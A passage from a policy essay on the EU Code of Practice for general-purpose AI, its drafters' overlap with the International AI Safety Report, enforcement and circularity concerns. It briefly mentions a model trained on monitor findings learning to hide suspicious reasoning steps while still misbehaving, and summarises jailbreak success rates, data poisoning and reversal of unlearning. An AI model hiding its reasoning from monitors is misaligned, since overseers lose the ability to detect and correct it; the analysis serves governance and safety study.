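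Bengio co-wrote both papers cited in that passage, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) and *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). Two of his co-authors on the first, David Dalrymple and Stuart Russell, were senior advisers to the Report. The Report describes the approach's advantages at some length, then says that nobody had demonstrated practically useful guarantees for general-purpose models. Elsewhere, the January edition says that no practical technique could provide even approximate guarantees.

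The January assessment is therefore no better than the interim report's at explaining why the Code includes the example. Bengio's research programme is a better explanation, since he was working on such guarantees while he chaired the group that drafted the list. This evidence is circumstantial, because someone else could have proposed the example. The example also has little practical effect, because it is one of eight optional examples and a Signatory that cannot provide the guarantees does not breach the Code.

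### The outside sources that the Code names

Samwald and colleagues do not mention the Report in the final safety and security chapter. They dropped the second draft's citation of the interim report and kept only a general reference to "international approaches".

The chapter does name a few outside sources. Measure 7.3 gives RAND's report on securing model weights as an example of guidance that a company can compare its security with. Under Measure 2.1, on identifying risks, Signatories are to consider relevant information from the AI Office, the Scientific Panel of Independent Experts, and other initiatives that the AI Office endorses for this purpose, such as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

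The Report could still reach companies through these rules. The AI Office could endorse it under Measure 2.1, or a Signatory could find it in one of the literature reviews that Measure 3.1 suggests. But it has no special status in the Code, and a company can meet the state-of-the-art requirements without reading it.

### Is the standard too vague, or too demanding?

DOT Europe's complaint that parts of the third draft went beyond the AI Act could easily apply to the state-of-the-art rules. Article 55's wording on evaluations supports Measure 3.2, but the drafters extended the standard to Frameworks, risk modelling and risk estimation. They also defined it as going beyond best practice, which the Act does not do.

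The main reply is that lawmakers left this work to the drafters. According to CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice at a Crucial Phase*, a commentary from an American think tank, the Act contains only very high-level provisions on these models and delegates the details to the Code. Companies can also decline to sign. For those that sign, recital (c) makes the required scrutiny proportionate to the risk, and models no riskier than an established safe one carry lighter duties. This is a good answer to the legal objection, at least for a voluntary document.

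It answers the charge of vagueness less well, because the forefront of research could include a method from a single paper that no company has tried at scale, and experts could reasonably disagree about whether such a method counts. The second draft's test for evaluations relied on the opinion of most AI safety researchers, and the final Code has no equivalent. Measure 10.1 requires Signatories to record why they chose a particular method and to show the record to the AI Office on request. The record gives the two sides something to discuss, but a company may still not know in advance whether its choice will be good enough. The drafters expected formal European standards to replace the Code eventually, and these could settle some of the uncertainty.

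Other critics thought the Code required too little. The Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out that the third draft drew on company practice, and said its safeguards had been "considerably diluted" since the first draft. Both groups of critics could be right, because the Code could go beyond the wording of the Act while requiring little that was new to the leading developers.

In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) went through the third draft's safety and security measures one by one and collected relevant passages from leading companies' public documents. A measure with a clear precedent is hard to dismiss as unrealistic. But companies may not follow their published policies, and a precedent at one company does not make a method common practice. Under the final definitions, a method that only one laboratory has adopted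 could well be the state of the art. Companies that lag behind the leaders on safety would then have to do the most to meet the standard.

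## Later reports, enforcement and the question of circularity, July 2025 to December 2026

After the drafters finished the Code, the Report's team published a Key Update on safeguards in November 2025 and the second full edition of the Report in February 2026. Both discuss the Code alongside other attempts to govern AI. In August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to enforce the duties that the Code spells out, so a disagreement over the state of the art could then cost a company money.

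### Better safeguards that still fail

Bengio, Clare and Prunkl introduced the first Key Update in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, explaining that the field was moving too fast for one report a year. That update covered capabilities and risks. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covered technical safeguards and companies' risk management, which is close to WG3's old brief. The team does not appear to have issued a third update by December 2026.

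The Second Key Update reported that inputs designed to get round a model's safeguards succeeded less often against newer models, according to developers' own figures up to July 2025. But attackers who had ten attempts still succeeded about half the time. One study crowd-sourced such attacks and collected more than 60,000 successful ones. In the February 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues extended the data to August 2025 and still called the success rate relatively high.

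The measured success rate of attacks depends heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a 50% success rate over ten attempts would mean about 7% per attempt, and an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed 99.9% of the time. This is only an illustration, because real attackers learn from their failures and so their attempts are not independent. But it shows how a company could correctly report that its model resists 93% of attacks while an outside tester correctly reports that the same model fails half the time within ten attempts.

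Attackers can also target the training data. As few as 250 malicious documents can make a model misbehave in response to particular prompts, and some research suggests that this requires few resources regardless of the model's size.

Developers' main answer is defence in depth. The Second Key Update describes layers of safeguards in training, the product and monitoring after release, with society's ability to absorb harm as the last layer. It calls current techniques "all flawed" but says combining them can offer much stronger protection. Even several layers can fail against an attacker who designs a separate attack for each one.

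Models with downloadable weights are harder to protect. Their capabilities lagged those of the leading closed models by less than a year at the time. Retraining on fewer than 100 examples could reverse machine unlearning. Removing dangerous material before training looked more promising. The 2026 edition cites research in which this approach resisted harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards, though the model may also lose some useful abilities.

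At least 12 companies had published frameworks for managing severe risks by November 2025, more than double the number at the start of the year. At least six of them (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) had also signed the Code. The 2026 edition compares the risks that the 12 frameworks cover. Only Google DeepMind's covers all four risks that are mandatory under the Code, although G42's comes close. Manipulation is the risk most often missing. Companies may since have added it in the Frameworks they wrote for the Code.

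### What a moving frontier asks of a Signatory

Measure 5.1 leaves "sufficiently robust" undefined, and these findings suggest that what counts as sufficient depends partly on how many attempts an attacker gets. A company can limit attempts on a hosted model by watching for users who keep probing it and closing their accounts. Once it releases the weights, attackers can try as often as they like without anyone seeing. The same model may therefore need much stronger protection if its developer plans to release it openly.

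The later evidence also changes the value of the Code's own examples of mitigations, without anyone amending the text:

- **Filtering training data.** The drafters listed this in December 2024, when the interim report discussed it mainly as a remedy for bias. By 2026 it was one of the better-supported defences for open-weight models, especially against complex misuse such as weapons development. On this point the drafters were ahead of the Report.
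- **Making a model's reasoning transparent.** Monitoring the reasoning helps developers spot problems. But if they train the model on what the monitor finds, it may learn to hide suspicious steps and still misbehave. A Signatory that relies on this mitigation has to be careful about what it trains on.
- **Quantitative safety guarantees.** Mathematical proofs of safety still did not scale to large models in February 2026.

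If leading developers all layer their defences, a Signatory will struggle to show that a single filter is an appropriate defence against a severe risk, even though the Code does not require layers. Other developers' practice matters even more for Frameworks, which must be state of the art. If one company's framework covers manipulation properly, the others can no longer claim that nobody knows how to do it.

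The Report's age limits its use as a guide to the frontier. The 2026 edition covers evidence published before December 2025, so its newest material was a year old by the end of 2026. It can help show that a company has fallen behind, but not that a company has kept up.

### How the later editions treat the Code

The table sets out the main passages on the Code in the two publications.

| Publication and topic | Treatment of the Code | Type |
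|---|---|---|
| Second Key Update, summary of institutional approaches | One of several frameworks that "emphasise transparency and oversight" | Description |
| Second Key Update, early governance approaches | One of the "early efforts to formalise technical safeguards"; too early to tell whether they will work | Description, with judgement withheld |
| 2026 edition, institutional challenges | A source for EU measures to generate evidence, which "may increase transparency and accountability" | Mildly favourable |
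| 2026 edition, risk mitigation | Cited with Google DeepMind's framework for criteria on when a risk is acceptable | Evidence of current practice |
| 2026 edition, risk governance | An example of allocating responsibility for risk within a company | Evidence of current practice |
| 2026 edition, company reporting | "functions as a voluntary framework"; more than two dozen companies have signed | Description |
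| 2026 edition, regulation | Guidance that supports compliance with the AI Act; too early to assess the effects of such rules in detail | Description, with judgement withheld |

None of these passages assesses whether the Code's requirements are the right ones. The 2026 edition is more critical of companies' voluntary frameworks than of the Code, saying that they rarely use explicit numerical risk thresholds and have had little external checking. There was less evidence about the Code, which was only a few months old, and the edition treats new Chinese and Californian rules just as briefly. The writers do not seem to have favoured the Code.

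The two publications also did not disclose who wrote the Code. The Second Key Update lists Bengio as chair, Privitera in the writing group and Marietje Schaake as a senior adviser, and it thanks Markus Anderljung for feedback. All four had chaired or vice-chaired working groups for the Code, but the Update gives only their other affiliations. The contributor list and risk management chapter of the 2026 edition do not mention these roles either. Both publications cite the Code as a European Commission document, so the drafters' names do not appear in the references.

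This gap is strange because the team does flag another kind of interest. The Second Key Update puts an asterisk on every reference that an AI company published and every preprint with at least half its authors at for-profit AI companies. Readers can therefore see when a developer is the source of a claim about its own safeguards, but not that the Report's chair helped write the rules under discussion. The drafters' names have been public since the Commission announced them in 2024, but few readers of a scientific review will look up an old press notice.

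### Who signed, and what the AI Office can enforce

Twenty-six companies had signed the Code by 1 August 2025, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Meta refused, saying that the Code restricted innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Meta still has to comply with the AI Act. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report names 27 signatories as of December 2025.

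The Act's duties for general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them for another year. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* lists the powers now available: demanding information, requesting access to a model for testing, requiring a company to mitigate risks, and restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model. They also include fines, which Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts at up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

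The AI Office says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", which it had already been holding for a year, and to use its powers where the dialogues are not enough. It also says most relevant providers have signed the Code and are implementing it. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that on 24 August 2026 the Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers.

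The legal duty comes from the Act, so a Signatory that falls short of the Code mainly loses its easiest way to show that it complies with the Act. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) names the Code's four mandatory risks and adds threats to fundamental rights, so a Signatory cannot assume that the regulator cares only about those four. Civil society groups had accused the drafters of retreating on fundamental rights.

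It is unclear whether the AI Office can check much of this. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began. By October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, as Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

### Where the AI Office gets its science

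A unit of that size cannot survey the whole field itself, and the Report is a convenient substitute. But the AI Office has other sources. The Commission's enforcement notice, which does not mention the Report, describes a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, which had recently held its first meeting, and a new Lead Scientific Adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate.

The European Commission's guidance *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets Commitment 8, which covers who within a company is responsible for systemic risk. It uses the ordinary methods of EU legal interpretation and compares the Code with best practice in other safety-critical industries. Because Commitment 8 concerns internal governance, the guidance does not show how the AI Office will judge technical mitigations.

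It is still unclear whether the AI Office, the Scientific Panel or the Signatory Taskforce (a forum for companies that have signed the Code) treats the Report as evidence of the state of the art, or whether any Signatory does so in its Framework. The worry about circularity depends on the answer.

### The case for shared leadership

Speed is a good reason to have the same people lead both projects. The 2026 edition says that leading AI systems improve from month to month while major laws take years, and that some institutions struggle to build enough technical capacity. If so, it made sense for the AI Office to appoint Bengio and Privitera, who had just reviewed the literature and could start drafting in October 2024 without spending months finding out which mitigations worked. Tech Policy Press's commentator made a related point about the vice-chairs' expertise.

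The evidence is mixed on whether shared leaders kept the science and the rules consistent. The Code and the report both use capability thresholds, as companies already did. But they still define "systemic risk" differently, and the 2026 edition includes a footnote to warn readers of the difference.

### The case against it

A critic could object that the same small group of people is defining both the evidence and companies' duties. The Code would be used to justify itself if it told companies to adopt a practice, the Report cited the Code as evidence that the practice exists, and the AI Office then cited the Report as evidence that the practice is state of the art.

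The first two steps have happened for the allocation of responsibility for risk. The Code requires it, and the 2026 edition cites the Code as an example. There is no evidence yet that the AI Office has taken the third step. The 2026 edition also cites other research, so its account would still have support without the Code.

The circularity objection is much weaker for technical safeguards, where the Report relies on experiments and test results disclosed by developers. Bengio's role in the Code does not affect how often an attack succeeds, and other researchers can repeat the tests.

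He and his colleagues do influence which ideas get attention, though. The Second Key Update discusses identifiers for AI agents and cites *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), a paper whose authors include Anderljung and WG3's other vice-chair, Nitarshan Rajkumar. The Code lists identification for AI agents as an example of a mitigation, and Rajkumar's own research is at least as likely a source for that example as the Report is. Similarly, Bengio's research may explain the example on quantitative guarantees.

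The Report's scope has also moved closer to the Code's. The 2026 edition focuses on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves out bias, privacy, environmental effects and copyright, which the January 2025 edition covered. Its stated reasons are an extensive consultation and a wish to complement other work, including that of the UN's scientific panel on AI. These are reasonable grounds, and nothing shows that the Code prompted the change. But CDT had used the 2025 edition's wider scope to criticise the Code, and the 2026 edition is less useful for such criticism.

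The UN panel covers human rights and democracy, so it could fill some of the gap. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) notes that Bengio co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. He also chairs the Report, so the panel would not provide a fully independent second opinion on it.

Bengio's public advocacy adds to the problem. In September 2026 he told the UN Security Council that the leading companies "offer no convincing technical solutions" to the catastrophic risks they admit, according to *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*. In an October post, he urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier AI companies. A Signatory trying to persuade the AI Office that its mitigations are good enough might reasonably doubt that he is a neutral judge of the evidence. Both statements came after the Code and the 2026 edition,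 so they are not evidence that he slanted either, but they could affect how companies receive the next edition.

### How well the replies hold up

There is a good answer to the charge that the Report is one man's view. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) describes a nominated advisory panel and experts with collective discretion over the content. Australia's representative on the panel, for example, was a research director at the country's national science agency (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *International AI safety report 2026*, 2025). The companies that reviewed the draft, including Meta, which had refused to sign the Code, could also object to the evidence.

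The consultation and the AI Office's oversight were a similar check on the Code, so Bengio could not simply have written his own conclusions into either document.

These checks have limits. The advisory panel gave only technical feedback, and reviewers are better at catching errors than at noticing what the writers chose to leave out. The disclaimer that the Report does not necessarily represent its chair's views separates the Report from his speeches and posts, but it does not address his part in writing a code that the Report describes. Adding the drafters' roles to the list of contributors in the next edition would address it and would take only a few lines.
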